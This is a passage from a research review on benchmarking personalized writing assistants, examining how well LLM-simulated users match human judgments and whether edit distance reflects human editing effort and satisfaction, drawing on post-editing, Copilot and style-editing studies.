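The evidence is more favorable when researchers only want to know which agent is better. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which, then ranked them. One was an ordinary Llama model, and another received a description of the person in its prompt. The other two were fine-tuned on the earlier ratings, one on everyone's pooled ratings and the other with an additional component for each person.

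GPT-4o then simulated each participant, using their demographic details and what they had written about their values and wishes. When it held its own conversations with the four models, its overall ranking matched the human one: personalized fine-tuning first, then pooled fine-tuning, the ordinary model, and the prompted model last.

GPT-4o was much worse at predicting what each person liked. It chose the participant's favorite model in 32% of cases, compared with 25% for random guessing. When it read the participant's own conversations instead of holding new ones, it was right in 40% of cases. As a ceiling, Kirk and colleagues measured how often participants' rankings and separate numerical ratings had the same favorite, which was 69% of the time.

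A simulation can get the overall order right despite such poor individual predictions because many errors cancel out. GPT-4o ranked the first model in its prompt best in 45% of cases and the last model best in only 7%. The researchers shuffled the order, so this bias didn't favor any model overall. GPT-4o's rankings also reflected some general preferences that people share, such as a preference for longer conversations. These shared preferences can produce the right overall order even if the simulation has no information about the individual.

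PRELUDE is supposed to measure adaptation to one person's taste, and the closest test of that in *PRISM-X* is the comparison between the two fine-tuned models. People rated the personalized model only about 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale. GPT-4o ranked the two models in the same order as people did when it held its own conversations, but reversed the order when it read the human ones. So the simulation reliably detected the large differences between models, but not the small one from personalization.

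*SimulatorArena* compared human and simulated users' ratings of writing assistants. In 459 conversations, people worked with an assistant on an email or letter, a blog post or a piece of creative writing, then rated the assistant. GPT-4o played the same users in simulated conversations, and a language model rated the assistant in those. Grouping the ratings by assistant and document type gave 27 averages to compare. The rank correlation between human and simulated ratings was 0.55 with a basic prompt and 0.70 with a detailed profile of each user's background, preferences and way of writing. Replacing GPT-4o with Gemini 2.0 Flash in the detailed-profile condition raised the correlation to 0.74.

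A rank correlation of 0.70 means that the simulation puts roughly three out of four pairs of assistants in the right order. This is useful for discarding poor assistants but not for choosing between two good ones. Even this figure may be optimistic. The researchers extracted each profile from the human conversation that the simulation was meant to reproduce, so the profiles contained information about the person that a benchmark designer normally wouldn't have. People also gave most of the nine assistants similar ratings and clearly disliked only the two Phi-3 models, so part of the correlation may come from ranking those two below the rest.

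People also disagree with one another. When two participants worked on the same topic with the same assistant, they gave it different ratings 78.5% of the time, and 41.9% of the pairs differed by more than one point out of ten. A simulated user can't match everyone, so a fair test should compare how much it disagrees with people to how much they disagree with each other. Gao and colleagues report only averages over their three editors, so their results don't allow this comparison for PRELUDE.

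### Training a model to be the user

Chatbots may make poor simulated users because developers train them to be helpful assistants. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained UserLM-8b on the human side of about 344,000 conversations with ChatGPT. The model reads the conversation so far and a short statement of what the user wants, then predicts the user's next message or ends the conversation.

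UserLM-8b's messages resembled people's much more closely than GPT-4o's did. An AI-text detector that scored messages out of 100 for being human gave real users' messages an average of 90, UserLM-8b's 80 and GPT-4o's 3. UserLM-8b was also better at ending conversations when a person would have, while GPT-4o hardly ever ended one.

When GPT-4o was the assistant on math and programming tasks, it scored 74.6% with another GPT-4o simulating the user and 57.4% with UserLM-8b in that role. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, but they didn't have people do the same tasks. Some of the drop may be due to missing information, since UserLM-8b passed on only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with 85% for GPT-4o.

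On τ-bench, where researchers had people do the same tasks, UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on the index of human-likeness, below GPT-4o's 71.2. UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. The researchers think small trained models have trouble following complicated role instructions. Training on human messages evidently helps a model sound like a person, but the model may still play a particular person badly.

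An editor for PRELUDE would need to revise drafts as people do and also follow the profile. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) adds the requirement that a set of simulated users should show the same range of behavior as real ones. For a writing benchmark, that range would include people who only cut sentences, people who rewrite everything and people who leave the draft alone. A model couldn't learn this range from UserLM-8b's training data, which contain messages to a chatbot rather than revisions of its drafts. Developers would need many human revisions, preferably with a record of each person's goal, so that the model could learn how often people stop editing before they reach it.

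## Does edit distance track human effort?

Edit distance might be a poor measure of effort even if a simulated user edited exactly as people do. Gao and colleagues write that the cost "measures the user's efforts on making edits" and that a higher distance generally implies more effort. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* also treats the distance as a proxy for editing effort. Researchers can't test this assumption with a simulated user, because a language model does about as much computing for a word it copies as for one it changes. They could have tested it with the human participants in that study, but they report only the participants' total time, which averaged 28 minutes for ten summaries.

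Translation offers better evidence, because many translators work as post-editors, correcting machine-written text, and researchers have timed them. *Edit Distances and Their Applications to Downstream Tasks* (do Carmo and Kanojia, 2024) warns that people often assume edit distances accurately represent a post-editor's work, and that this assumption influences translators' pay rates.

### Time, keystrokes and thought

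Translation researchers usually divide post-editing effort into three kinds, following Hans Krings's book *Repairing Texts* (2001):

- *Temporal effort* is the time a person spends on the text.
- *Technical effort* is the physical work of typing, deleting, cutting and pasting.
- *Cognitive effort* is the mental work of finding the errors and deciding how to fix them.

Koponen (2012), in *Comparing human perceptions of post-editing effort with post-editing operations*, explains that Krings saw time as combining physical and mental work, with mental work as the decisive part. Edit distance is closest to technical effort, the physical work of changing the text, because it counts those changes.

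Researchers can measure time with a clock and typing with a keystroke logger, but they have to infer mental work from pauses, eye movements or people's own ratings. They can't calculate it by subtracting typing time from total time, because people also think while they type, as Lacruz, Denkowski and Lavie (2014) note in *Cognitive Demand and Cognitive Effort in Post-Editing*.

### Human-targeted translation edit rate

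Most of these studies measure distance with *human-targeted translation edit rate*, or HTER, which Snover and colleagues introduced together with translation edit rate. A person first corrects the machine's translation, and a program then compares the two versions, counting a moved passage as one edit:

$$\text{HTER} = \frac{\text{smallest number of edits}}{\text{length in words}}$$

*Estimating post-editing effort* (Scarton, Forcada and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a machine translation that reads "Do buy this product, it's their craziest invention!" when the source advised against buying it. Inserting "not" takes a second and counts as one edit in a corrected sentence of nine words, an HTER of 11%. But the faulty sentence is fluent, so an editor who doesn't compare it with the source may never notice the error.

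Koponen divides the number of edits by the length of the corrected version, as in this example. Snover and colleagues instead divide by the average length of independent reference translations, because "crafty annotators" could otherwise lower their edit rate by writing long corrections. Misra and colleagues' normalized cost has a similar weakness, because the agent can lower it by writing long drafts.

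The procedure Snover and colleagues used to measure translation quality shows that making the fewest edits can take more work than making many. They coached four annotators to correct sentences with as few edits as possible, which took three to seven minutes per sentence. They explain that annotators without this goal would choose the easiest method, such as copying an existing reference translation over the machine's version, which is quick but leads to a much higher HTER. Similarly, a user who pastes last month's email over an assistant's draft would have a high edit distance despite doing little work.

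### How closely distance follows time

Scarton and colleagues hired five professional translators to each correct the same 1,047 segments (roughly, sentences) machine-translated from English into Spanish. Software recorded their keystrokes and the time they spent on each segment. Devatine and Abraham later reanalyzed these records with other distance measures. Moorkens, O'Brien and colleagues ran a smaller study, *Correlations of perceived post-editing effort with measurements of actual effort* (2015), in which four experienced translators corrected 80 segments machine-translated from English into Brazilian Portuguese while an eye tracker followed their gaze.

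| Study | Distance | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moorkens and colleagues | HTER | average time per segment | 0.52 |
| Scarton and colleagues | HTER | time per word | 0.58 to 0.71 |
| Scarton and colleagues | edit rate against an independent translation | time per word | 0.20 to 0.32 |
| Devatine and Abraham, same translators | Levenshtein distance | editing time | 0.55 to 0.73 |
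| Devatine and Abraham, same translators | HTER | editing time | 0.26 to 0.38 |
| Devatine and Abraham, same translators | Levenshtein distance | number of keystrokes | 0.82 to 0.91 |

Each range covers five correlations, one for each translator. Edit distance correlates strongly with keystrokes and moderately with time, as expected if it measures technical effort. A smaller distance is therefore evidence of less work, though weak evidence for any single text.

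To track effort, edit distance has to be measured between a draft and the editor's own correction of it. When Scarton and colleagues instead compared each machine translation with one that somebody else had written independently, the correlation between distance and editing time fell by more than half. This supports PRELUDE's choice to compare the draft with the user's revision of it. In PLUME, the user and the agent write separately, so edit distance would be a poor measure of effort even if the user were human.

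HTER seems to correlate well with editing time in Scarton and colleagues' analysis and poorly in Devatine and Abraham's, although both use the same translators and segments. The two papers use different correlation coefficients, but text length probably explains much of the difference. Longer segments take more time and usually need more edits, so raw distance and total time rise together. HTER adjusts the distance for length, and Scarton and colleagues also adjusted the time, but Devatine and Abraham apparently didn't. PRELUDE's raw total is therefore the better guide to a user's total editing time, and Misra and colleagues' normalized cost is the better guide to the effort per word of a draft.

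Length can also make a raw distance look more informative than it is. In *QE4PE* (2025), a study of professional post-editors, the length of the machine's text was one of the two main factors that increased editing time. Part of the correlation between raw distance and total time may exist because long texts take longer to read.

### When distance and effort diverge

Moorkens and colleagues report the times and edit rates of individual translators for a few sample segments. Three of them show how much can vary even when everyone corrects the same text:

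| | Translator 1 | Translator 2 | Translator 3 | Translator 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment A: seconds | 51 | 39 | 146 | 44 |
| Segment A: edit rate | 56% | 8% | 56% | 28% |
| Segment B: seconds | 43 | 45 | 92 | 32 |
| Segment B: edit rate | 0% | 35% | 35% | 47% |
| Segment C: seconds | 7 | 6 | 47 | 7 |
| Segment C: edit rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In segment A, translators 1 and 3 had the same edit rate, but one took almost three times as long as the other. In segment B, the translator who changed the most was the fastest, while translator 1 spent 43 seconds and changed nothing. A benchmark using edit distance would count those 43 seconds as no effort. Distraction may explain some of this variation, such as the 47 seconds translator 3 spent on a segment the others approved in six or seven.

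Eye-tracking data suggest that translators spent much of the unexplained time looking at the text. The number of times their eyes rested on a segment correlated at 0.94 with time but only 0.43 with edit rate. However, edit rate correlated at 0.76 with how long their eyes rested each time, so it is still related to mental work.

The evidence from pauses is also mixed. Lacruz and colleagues had five translation students each correct 90 short segments from Spanish talks, and counted every pause of at least 0.3 seconds. HTER correlated at 0.75 with the number of pauses per word. Part of this correlation may be mechanical, since someone who makes more edits has more occasions to stop typing. In *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021), average pause length had almost no correlation with any of three text metrics, including HTER. Edit distance may therefore track the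 number of pauses better than their length.

A short edit can take a lot of thought when the text doesn't contain the information needed to make it. Lacruz and colleagues give two examples translated from Spanish: anyone can fix "he drink the coffee" without the original, but fixing "Helen Monica helps" requires it. Errors that required the original were more closely linked to pauses (0.56) than errors that didn't (0.43). Similarly, if an assistant's summary wrongly gives 1602 as the year a city was founded, the user has to check the article before changing one number.

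Koponen looked for sentences where people's impressions and the edit rate disagreed. Three professional translators had scored machine translations by how much editing they seemed to need. She compared 37 lightly corrected sentences that had bad scores with 37 lightly corrected sentences that had good scores. Editors had changed about the same share of words in both groups, 23% and 21%. But the sentences with bad scores were longer, averaging 40 tokens compared with 19, and editors had moved more of their words. Among heavily corrected sentences, those with good scores more often needed only a different form of the same word, such as a plural.

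These scores are an uncertain measure of mental effort, because the scale asked what share of the text needed editing, and a translator might have guessed wrong. Moorkens and colleagues didn't find the same link between length and bad scores. Impressions after the work can be unreliable too, so asking users how hard they worked can't replace timing them. *Perception vs. reality* (Gaspari, Toral and colleagues, 2014) compared how long twenty media professionals spent post-editing with how long they thought they had spent. According to Moorkens and colleagues' summary, the professionals' impressions of speed were biased against post-editing, and they continued to prefer translating from scratch.

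Edit distance can overstate the effort of a long deletion, because a person can select a paragraph and remove it with one key. In Koponen's data, the number of deleted words had practically no correlation with how much editing a sentence seemed to need (0.08 in the lightly corrected sentences and 0.14 in the heavily corrected ones). These were single sentences, though, and deciding which paragraph of a report to cut may take a lot of thought.

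### Would weighting the edits help?

One possible remedy is to count some edits more than others. *Time Is Effort* (Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues, 2025) provides the data to test this. Eight professional editors corrected the grammar of 5,789 English sentences, each in three versions: the original and the outputs of two automatic grammar tools. A different editor corrected each version of a sentence. Removing very slow corrections and merging duplicates left 14,112 timed corrections.

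Of the edit types, paraphrasing had the largest estimated effect on the time taken. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of paraphrasing edits added about 10 seconds, compared with 4.6 for punctuation and 1.9 for spelling. Whether the sentence needed any correction also affected the time.

However, accounting for these differences hardly improves predictions of editing time. Predictions from a simple statistical model that distinguished only replacements, missing words and unnecessary words correlated at 0.559 with the actual times. Distinguishing 24 types of edit raised the correlation to 0.565. Both models also included sentence length and the number of edited words, but their predictions were still off by about 19 seconds on average, for sentences that took roughly half a minute to edit. *Comparison of temporal, technical and cognitive dimension measurements for post-editing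 effort* (Cumbreño and Aranberri, 2019) reports a preliminary experiment that likewise found no significant differences in effort between six types of error tested in isolation.

Better weights would therefore make edit distance only a slightly more accurate measure of time. Most of what it misses seems to depend on the person, or on work that doesn't show in the finished text.

### Work that disappears from the text

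Edit distance compares the first and last versions of a text, so it can't measure what the user did in between. Suppose the draft contains the sentence "We will ship the order on Monday." The table shows what different users might do. It measures distance in whole words and counts deleting selected text as one keystroke.

| What the user does | Keystrokes | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces "Monday" with "Tuesday" | 13 | 1 |
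| Removes the sentence and retypes it with "Tuesday" | 35 | 1 |
| Changes "Monday" to "Tuesday", checks the calendar and changes it back | 26 | 0 |
| Checks the calendar and leaves the sentence alone | 0 | 0 |
| Selects the sentence and removes it | 1 | 7 |

The first two users ended up with the same sentence, but the second typed nearly three times as much. The third typed twice as much as the first but has an edit distance of zero, while the last user pressed one key and has the largest distance.

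Lacruz and colleagues distinguish the technical effort a correction requires from the effort the editor actually makes. HTER measures only the required effort. When an editor begins a change and then abandons it, HTER doesn't count the typing, the thinking or the decision to go back.

Scarton and colleagues compared how closely time tracked HTER and the number of keys each translator pressed per character, which includes retyped and abandoned text. Keystrokes correlated more strongly with time for all five translators, but for three of them the correlation was only 0.01 to 0.03 higher. The largest increase was from 0.62 to 0.75. HTER's omission of some keystrokes is therefore a modest problem when professionals correct single sentences, but it could be a larger one when people try out several openings for an email.

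A simulated user works differently. In PRELUDE, GPT-4 writes the revision from the first token to the last, including the parts it keeps, so there are no abandoned attempts to record. It also has no reason to save work, whereas a person may stop when the text is good enough. To test whether a prompt could imitate this, Devatine and Abraham told Claude 3 Sonnet to spend as little time as possible on improving an answer, and its changes tended to be smaller than without this instruction. PRELUDE's rewrite prompt could include a similar line, but the resulting edits would have to be compared with a busy person's to know whether they matched.

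### The same distance from different people

Edit distance is a poor guide to which of two people worked harder. Among Scarton and colleagues' translators, the one who changed the least (average HTER 0.25) took 3.66 seconds per word, 51% longer than the 2.42 seconds taken by a translator who changed slightly more (0.27).

Editors also disagree about how much to change. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), translators and experts in language technology corrected machine translations in a specialized field. The translators' average HTER was 8%, and the experts' was more than 10 points higher. The researchers conclude that the experts had to make more effort, but also suggest that translators are more familiar with post-editing and tend to follow its guidelines. If so, the experts may have made changes that the translators considered unnecessary, and the difference in HTER would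 reflect editing habits more than the difficulty of correcting the texts.

Even editing time doesn't transfer well from one person to another. Scarton and colleagues tested how well one translator's HTER and editing time predicted the other four translators' average time on the same segments. The correlations were between 0.45 and 0.62 for HTER and between 0.58 and 0.63 for time. Timing a single editor would therefore have been only somewhat better than using HTER to predict which segments would be hard for the others.

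These differences affect comparisons between benchmarks, but not comparisons within a benchmark that has one simulated user, since every agent there has the same editor. Misra and colleagues' agents had lower costs with Llama as the user than with Qwen, but this doesn't mean that Llama's edits would take a person less work.

### Drafts written by language models

Devatine and Abraham also tested edit distance on text from a language model. They put 200 accounting questions in French to Claude 3 Sonnet, without giving it the expert answers they had on file. Four accounting experts then each corrected all 200 replies using those answers. Each of the 800 recorded times runs from when an expert received a reply to when they submitted the corrected version, so it includes reading.

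| Distance | Correlation with time | With the expert answer attached to the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Compression distance | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Levenshtein distance | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Translation edit rate | 0.42 | 0.28 |

Levenshtein distance did about as well here as in translation, explaining 46% of the variation in time ($0.68^2 \approx 0.46$). Attaching the expert answer, so that pasted passages add little to the distance, raises the share explained by the compression distance from 50% to 66%. The same change makes Levenshtein distance a worse predictor, presumably because every unused word of the expert answer then counts as a deletion. A fair comparison uses each distance's best correlation with time, which is 0.81 for the compression distance and 0.68 for Levenshtein distance.

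The advantage of the compression distance depends on how people edit. The compression distance was no better than Levenshtein distance on the translators' data, and Devatine and Abraham suggest this is because the translators' software didn't directly support moving blocks of text. They also describe Levenshtein distance as a count of characters, while PRELUDE counts tokens, so a correlation of 0.68 may not apply exactly to PRELUDE's cost.

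A more serious limitation is that nearly all of these people were correcting errors, while PRELUDE's user changes almost nothing except style. Moorkens and colleagues told their translators to ignore problems of style, Lacruz and colleagues told their students the same, and Vadehra and colleagues asked for minimal edits without rewriting. The accounting experts could improve the replies in general, but their main job was to fix the content. Of the edits that Vadehra and colleagues analyzed, paraphrasing is the most similar to a style edit, and it had the largest effect on time. Style edits may therefore take longer than their edit distance suggests, but that is a guess until somebody times people who rewrite drafts to suit their taste.

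### Less editing and less time

A good first draft can reduce editing time much less than it reduces edits, because the user still has to read it and decide what to change. In a study by Vadehra and colleagues, editors took 31.2 seconds per sentence to correct the original text. When a grammar tool had already corrected it, they took 26.8 or 27.5 seconds, depending on the tool, a saving of 12% to 14%. They saw the original sentence next to the tool's version, so they had more to read.

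Extra information can slow people down. *QE4PE* tested highlights that marked possible errors in machine translations. On biomedical texts, two thirds of the translators who worked with highlights were slower with them than without, and some took twice as long.

A rough formula shows what this means for a benchmark. Let the user need $a$ seconds to read each word of the draft and $b$ seconds to make each edit:

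$$\text{time} \approx a\,|y| + b\,\Delta_{\text{edit}}(y, y')$$

Suppose $a = 0.3$ and $b = 2$. Three agents might then compare as follows:

| Agent | Words in draft | Edits | Reading | Editing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 40 | 60 s | 80 s | 140 s |
| B | 200 | 20 | 60 s | 40 s | 100 s |
| C | 400 | 15 | 120 s | 30 s | 150 s |

Agent B halves agent A's edit distance, but the user's time falls by only 29%. Agent C has the lowest edit distance but takes the user the most time. So when CIPHER cuts the edit cost of emails by 73%, a real user's time would fall by less than that, even if the user edited the same way GPT-4 does. Studies that time users directly, as PersonaMail's did, avoid this problem.

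### Which comparisons are sound

Edit distance tracks effort best when the same editor does the same task with drafts of similar length. Reading time is then about the same for each agent, and the editor's habits affect all agents alike. The correlations of 0.5 to 0.7 are for single texts. A total over 200 rounds is more reliable because a distracted minute in one round and a quick decision in another partly cancel out. If two versions of an agent write summaries of about 200 words and one has half the total edit distance of the other, the one with the lower total would very probably save some work for a person with the same editing habits.

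Averaging doesn't remove errors that always favor the same agent. If one agent writes much longer drafts, the user spends more time reading in every round, and edit distance doesn't count that time. In PRELUDE's summarization task, the explore-then-exploit agent wrote almost twice as many tokens as the no-learning agent, so their edit costs alone can't establish how much of a user's time either would take. Edit distance also misses the difference in effort if one agent's drafts mostly need cutting, which is quick, and another's need new sentences.

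Edit distance is also unsuitable for comparing effort across tasks. Changing ten words in a legal summary may require checking ten facts, while the same number of changes in a casual email may only adjust the tone. A developer also can't convert the distance into minutes or money without timing people. Timing a few people on a sample of drafts would give rough values for $a$ and $b$, which would at least show whether most of their time goes into reading or editing.

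## Does edit distance track satisfaction?

A user can be satisfied with the assistant's draft, with the final text, or with the experience of using the assistant. Suppose three managers each need a farewell speech for a colleague, and the assistant gives them all the same draft, full of stock phrases.

Ana dislikes the draft, but one line reminds her of a story. She deletes the rest, writes the speech around the story and is proud of the result. Ben dislikes it too, but the party starts in ten minutes, so he reads it out unchanged. He thinks the speech was poor but is glad he had one. Carla likes the draft and changes two words, but she has to check every date in it and decides to write the next speech herself.

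| | Draft | Final text | Interaction | Words edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | dislikes | likes | likes | 180 |
| Ben | dislikes | dislikes | likes | 0 |
| Carla | likes | likes | dislikes | 2 |

The assistant served Ben best and Ana worst by edit distance, but Ben is the only one who dislikes his final speech.

Real users' opinions can be just as mixed. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), participants were almost always unsatisfied with the AI's drafts, but many relied on them anyway, often with only small edits, and finished the task with a sense of ownership and satisfaction.

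### Ratings of single drafts

In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, people rated how appropriate each draft was for their assigned audience, from 0 to 100, and then edited it. The correlation between rating and edit distance was -0.32. People tended to edit lower-rated drafts more, but the ratings account for only about a tenth of the variation in edit distance ($0.32^2 \approx 0.10$).

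This correlation compares each person's drafts only with their other drafts, so it isn't affected by some people being stricter than others. If both measures were normally distributed, the draft with the smaller edit distance would be the one the person rated higher in about 60% of pairs:

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(0.32)}{\pi} \approx 0.60$$

A coin toss would be right 50% of the time.

Participants were told not to take too long, which may have weakened the link between their ratings and edit distance. Someone in a hurry might have rated a draft 40 and then cut only one sentence. The rating also isn't quite a measure of satisfaction, because the researchers chose the audience, and a participant could dislike a summary that suited that audience, such as busy managers.

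Excluding the people who left the first summary unchanged may also have lowered the correlation. With them included, the correlation between the ratings and the BERTScore similarity of draft and revision rises from 0.37 to 0.49. However, the reported degrees of freedom suggest that the higher figure pools everyone's summaries. If so, part of the increase could come from people who rate everything highly and edit little.

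Hurry can't be the whole explanation, because careful editors produced almost the same correlation. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024), 18 writers with formal training in creative writing edited 1,057 paragraphs by language models to improve them. The writers earned $100 for each batch of 25, which typically took three hours. They scored the quality of each original paragraph from 1 to 10, and these scores correlated with edit distance at -0.31.

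Part of the remaining variation comes from differences in how much each writer edits. When three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, one made 9.4 edits per paragraph on average and the others made 6.0 and 6.3. Chakrabarty and colleagues adjusted the scores for how strictly each writer rated, but edit distance is a raw count of characters, so these differences in habit weaken the correlation.

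The link is much clearer in averages. Paragraphs with a score of 2 received 10.2 edits on average, and those with a score of 10 received 2.4. As with effort, a total over 200 rounds should therefore be more informative about satisfaction than any single edit. Even paragraphs with top scores were usually edited, so a few edits are compatible with a very high opinion of the draft.

Invested users give similar results. Akoury, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *STORIUM*, added a text generator to an online storytelling game. Players could ask for a continuation of their story, edit it and publish it, and they then rated the generated text on several five-point scales. The researchers measured the share of it that players kept, under two settings of the generator:

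| Rating | Correlation with share kept, setting 1 | Correlation with share kept, setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the story | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Likability | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Coherence | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Fluency | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Likability is the closest of these to satisfaction with the draft, and it again accounts for about a tenth of the variation. Players gave the text an average likability of 3.3 and 3.2 out of 5 but kept only 16% and 10% of it. They evidently liked a lot of text that they then deleted. Three of the ten players interviewed said the model had inspired them or that parts of its text were useful, mostly as a source of names.

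### Comparing whole assistants

For a benchmark, edit distance only needs to rank agents, not predict the rating of every draft. The best evidence that it can rank them comes from *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022). In that study, 39 crowd workers corrected summaries by four language models, ten per session. The models received the worker's earlier corrections as examples, much like PRELUDE's edit-examples agent. After each session, the workers rated how helpful the assistant had been, and other people judged the unedited summaries.

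| Model | Edit distance (words) | Helpfulness (of 5) | Consistent with the article, according to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 12.4 | 4.2 | 65% |
| Davinci | 14.2 | 3.8 | 57% |
| Jumbo | 15.1 | 3.3 | 56% |
| TextBabbage | 16.3 | 3.4 | 89% |

Edit distance ranked the models in nearly the same order as users' helpfulness ratings. Outside evaluators rated TextBabbage's summaries by far the most consistent with the articles, yet users edited those summaries the most. Edit distance therefore matched users' opinions better than the outside consistency ratings did. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because it covers only four models.

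Workers also edited TextDavinci's summaries less as the session went on. They gave it the highest rating for improving over time, but that rating was only 2.6 out of 5. A falling edit distance doesn't necessarily mean that users feel the assistant is adapting to them.

In a second task, people wrote metaphors with suggestions from the same models. They accepted only 51% of TextDavinci's suggestions, the lowest share, but edited the accepted ones the least and were the most satisfied with their final sentences. They accepted 71% of Davinci's suggestions, found it the easiest to work with and were the most willing to use it again. Satisfaction with the text and with the interaction was thus highest for different models, although none of the differences in these ratings was statistically significant. Edit distance also doesn't count rejected suggestions, so an assistant can have a low distance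 while wasting much of the user's time.

Studies of commercial products often use acceptance as a sign of success. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) matched 2,047 survey responses from users of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, to their usage records. The share of suggestions a programmer accepted correlated at 0.24 with a perceived-productivity score that included questions about satisfaction. The study also recorded how often accepted code stayed unchanged, or changed by less than a third in Levenshtein distance, for up to ten minutes. These measures are closer to edit distance, but they predicted the score less well than acceptance did.

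*Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) presents Copilot's rising acceptance rate as evidence that programmers trust it more, and describes their reported productivity as "closely tied" to acceptance. A correlation of 0.24 is too weak to support that claim. People can also reject most of an assistant's suggestions and still like it. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) cites a study of one company in which programmers accepted 33% of Copilot's suggestions and 72% of the programmers were satisfied with Copilot.

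People can also edit a writing assistant's drafts heavily and still think well of it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers trials in which a language model drafted replies to patients. Clinicians used few of the drafts, nearly always had to edit them and didn't consistently save time, but many felt less burdened.

### What an untouched draft means

An untouched draft counts as perfect in PRELUDE, whose simulated user leaves a draft alone only if it judges that the draft fits the profile. A person might have any of several reasons:

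- *Approval*: they like it as it is.
- *Settling*: they see how it could be better, but it is good enough.
- *Inattention*: they haven't read it properly, or don't notice what is wrong.
- *Abandonment*: they give up on it and write their own text elsewhere, or write nothing.

Gröner and Chiou acknowledge that an unedited summary in their experiment could mean either that the summary was good or that the participant made little effort. By contrast, when freelance writers left most of their chatbot drafts nearly unchanged, *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* took this as a sign that most of them had obtained satisfactory texts. Some of Akoury and colleagues' players published stories made only of generated text for another reason, curiosity, and the researchers excluded those stories from the analysis.

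What people notice also depends on their experience. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, authors on average edited AI-generated abstracts less than human-written ones, but authors with doctorates edited the AI-generated ones substantially more. The study suggests that experience with academic writing helps people notice the peculiarities of AI text. If so, some authors without doctorates may have kept sentences they would have changed if someone had pointed out the problem.

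In at least one large study, approval seems to be the most common reason writers left AI text unedited. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, Röttger and colleagues had 1,501 people each write three paragraphs about political issues, edit AI paragraphs on the same issues, and then choose between the two versions. Participants left 77% of the AI paragraphs untouched and strictly preferred their own in only 15.7% of cases. Even if the AI paragraph was untouched in all of those cases, they would account for only about a fifth of the untouched paragraphs ($15.7/77 \approx 0.20$). Participants therefore considered at least about four fifths of the untouched paragraphs as good as their own or better.

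That bound comes from a study in which people had already written an alternative. In ordinary use they haven't, so researchers would need other data to tell the reasons apart. They could record reading time and whether the person used the text, plant a mistake such as a wrong name in a few drafts, or offer a second version that takes no effort to adopt.

| Reason | Reading time | Planted mistake | Free second version | Use of the text |
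|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | long enough | corrects it | often keeps the first | uses it |
| Settling | long enough | corrects it if serious | takes the better one | uses it |
| Inattention | often too short | misses it | may not compare them | uses it |
| Abandonment | any | leaves it | ignores it | discards it |

None of these signs is conclusive on its own, since a fast reader can approve of a draft in seconds. A rating would also help. Gröner and Chiou collected one for every draft, so their data could show whether people gave unedited summaries high or mediocre ratings.

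The share of drafts left untouched can understate an agent's progress, because people leave some drafts they dislike untouched and edit some they like. Suppose people leave 90% of the drafts they like untouched, and 40% of those they dislike. If they like half of an agent's drafts, they leave 65% untouched, and they dislike nearly a third of these. If the agent improves until they like 80% of its drafts, a gain of 30 percentage points, the untouched share rises by only 15 points, to 80%.

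Untouched drafts can also mislead an agent that learns from edits. CIPHER, for example, would take Ben's unedited speech as confirmation that he likes stock phrases.

### Editing for personal style

People can also sincerely approve of a text that differs from what they would have written. Baumler and colleagues tested this with writing tasks where people care about sounding like themselves, such as wedding vows and apologies. They recruited 100 people online and gave each six tasks. Participants wrote two of the texts without help. For the other four, they listed the details to include, received a draft from OpenAI's o4-mini and edited it to reflect their own style. They had to spend at least two minutes on each draft but didn't have to change anything. The researchers excluded anyone who never edited a draft or didn't finish, which left 81 people.

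The researchers compared styles using LUAR, a model that turns texts into vectors so that texts by the same author lie close together. Given one unassisted text, LUAR picked out the same person's other text from 81 candidates 45% of the time, compared with about 1% for random guessing.

The table shows how far editing moved the drafts toward the participants' own style. It gives the estimated average similarity for tasks where participants gave personal style the highest importance. A value of 1 would mean the vectors point in the same direction.

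| Similarity to | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's unassisted writing | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Text by the language model | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The gap between the two similarities shrank by about two fifths, but across all tasks the edited texts were still 1.43 standard deviations closer to the model's writing than to the participant's own.

Participants, however, rated their edited texts just as representative of their style as the ones they had written alone, with a difference of only 0.01 standard deviations. Their ratings of how well a text matched their style correlated with LUAR's measurements at only 0.24. When asked how they would like to do such tasks in the future, 58 of the 81 chose to edit a model's draft, 20 to write alone and 3 to use the draft as it was.

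Across all the texts, the number of characters changed correlated at 0.32 with the shift toward the participant's own style. One participant changed about 9% of the words in a draft of wedding vows, replacing "My love" with "My soon to be husband" and the partner's "quick wit" with "love". The result was slightly less like the participant's own writing than the draft had been, as measured by LUAR. Another participant changed about a third of an apology letter, which brought it much closer to their style.

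A user can therefore make few edits and be highly satisfied with text in a style they would not have produced themselves. An agent with a low edit cost may have learned the user's style, or it may write in a generic style that the user is happy to adopt. To tell which, a benchmark would need samples of the user's unassisted writing, as PLUME has.

### Is the person's own judgment the right standard?

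Arguably, none of this matters if the person is happy with the text. People ask for help with writing partly because they want something better than they would write themselves. PRELUDE's profiles also describe what a user wants from a text, which may have little to do with how the user writes. If someone feels that the vows sound right, it is not obvious that a vector model's output should override their judgment. Baumler and colleagues similarly argue that tools that would highlight the remaining traces of AI style could encroach on people's autonomy by prescribing what it means to sound like themselves.

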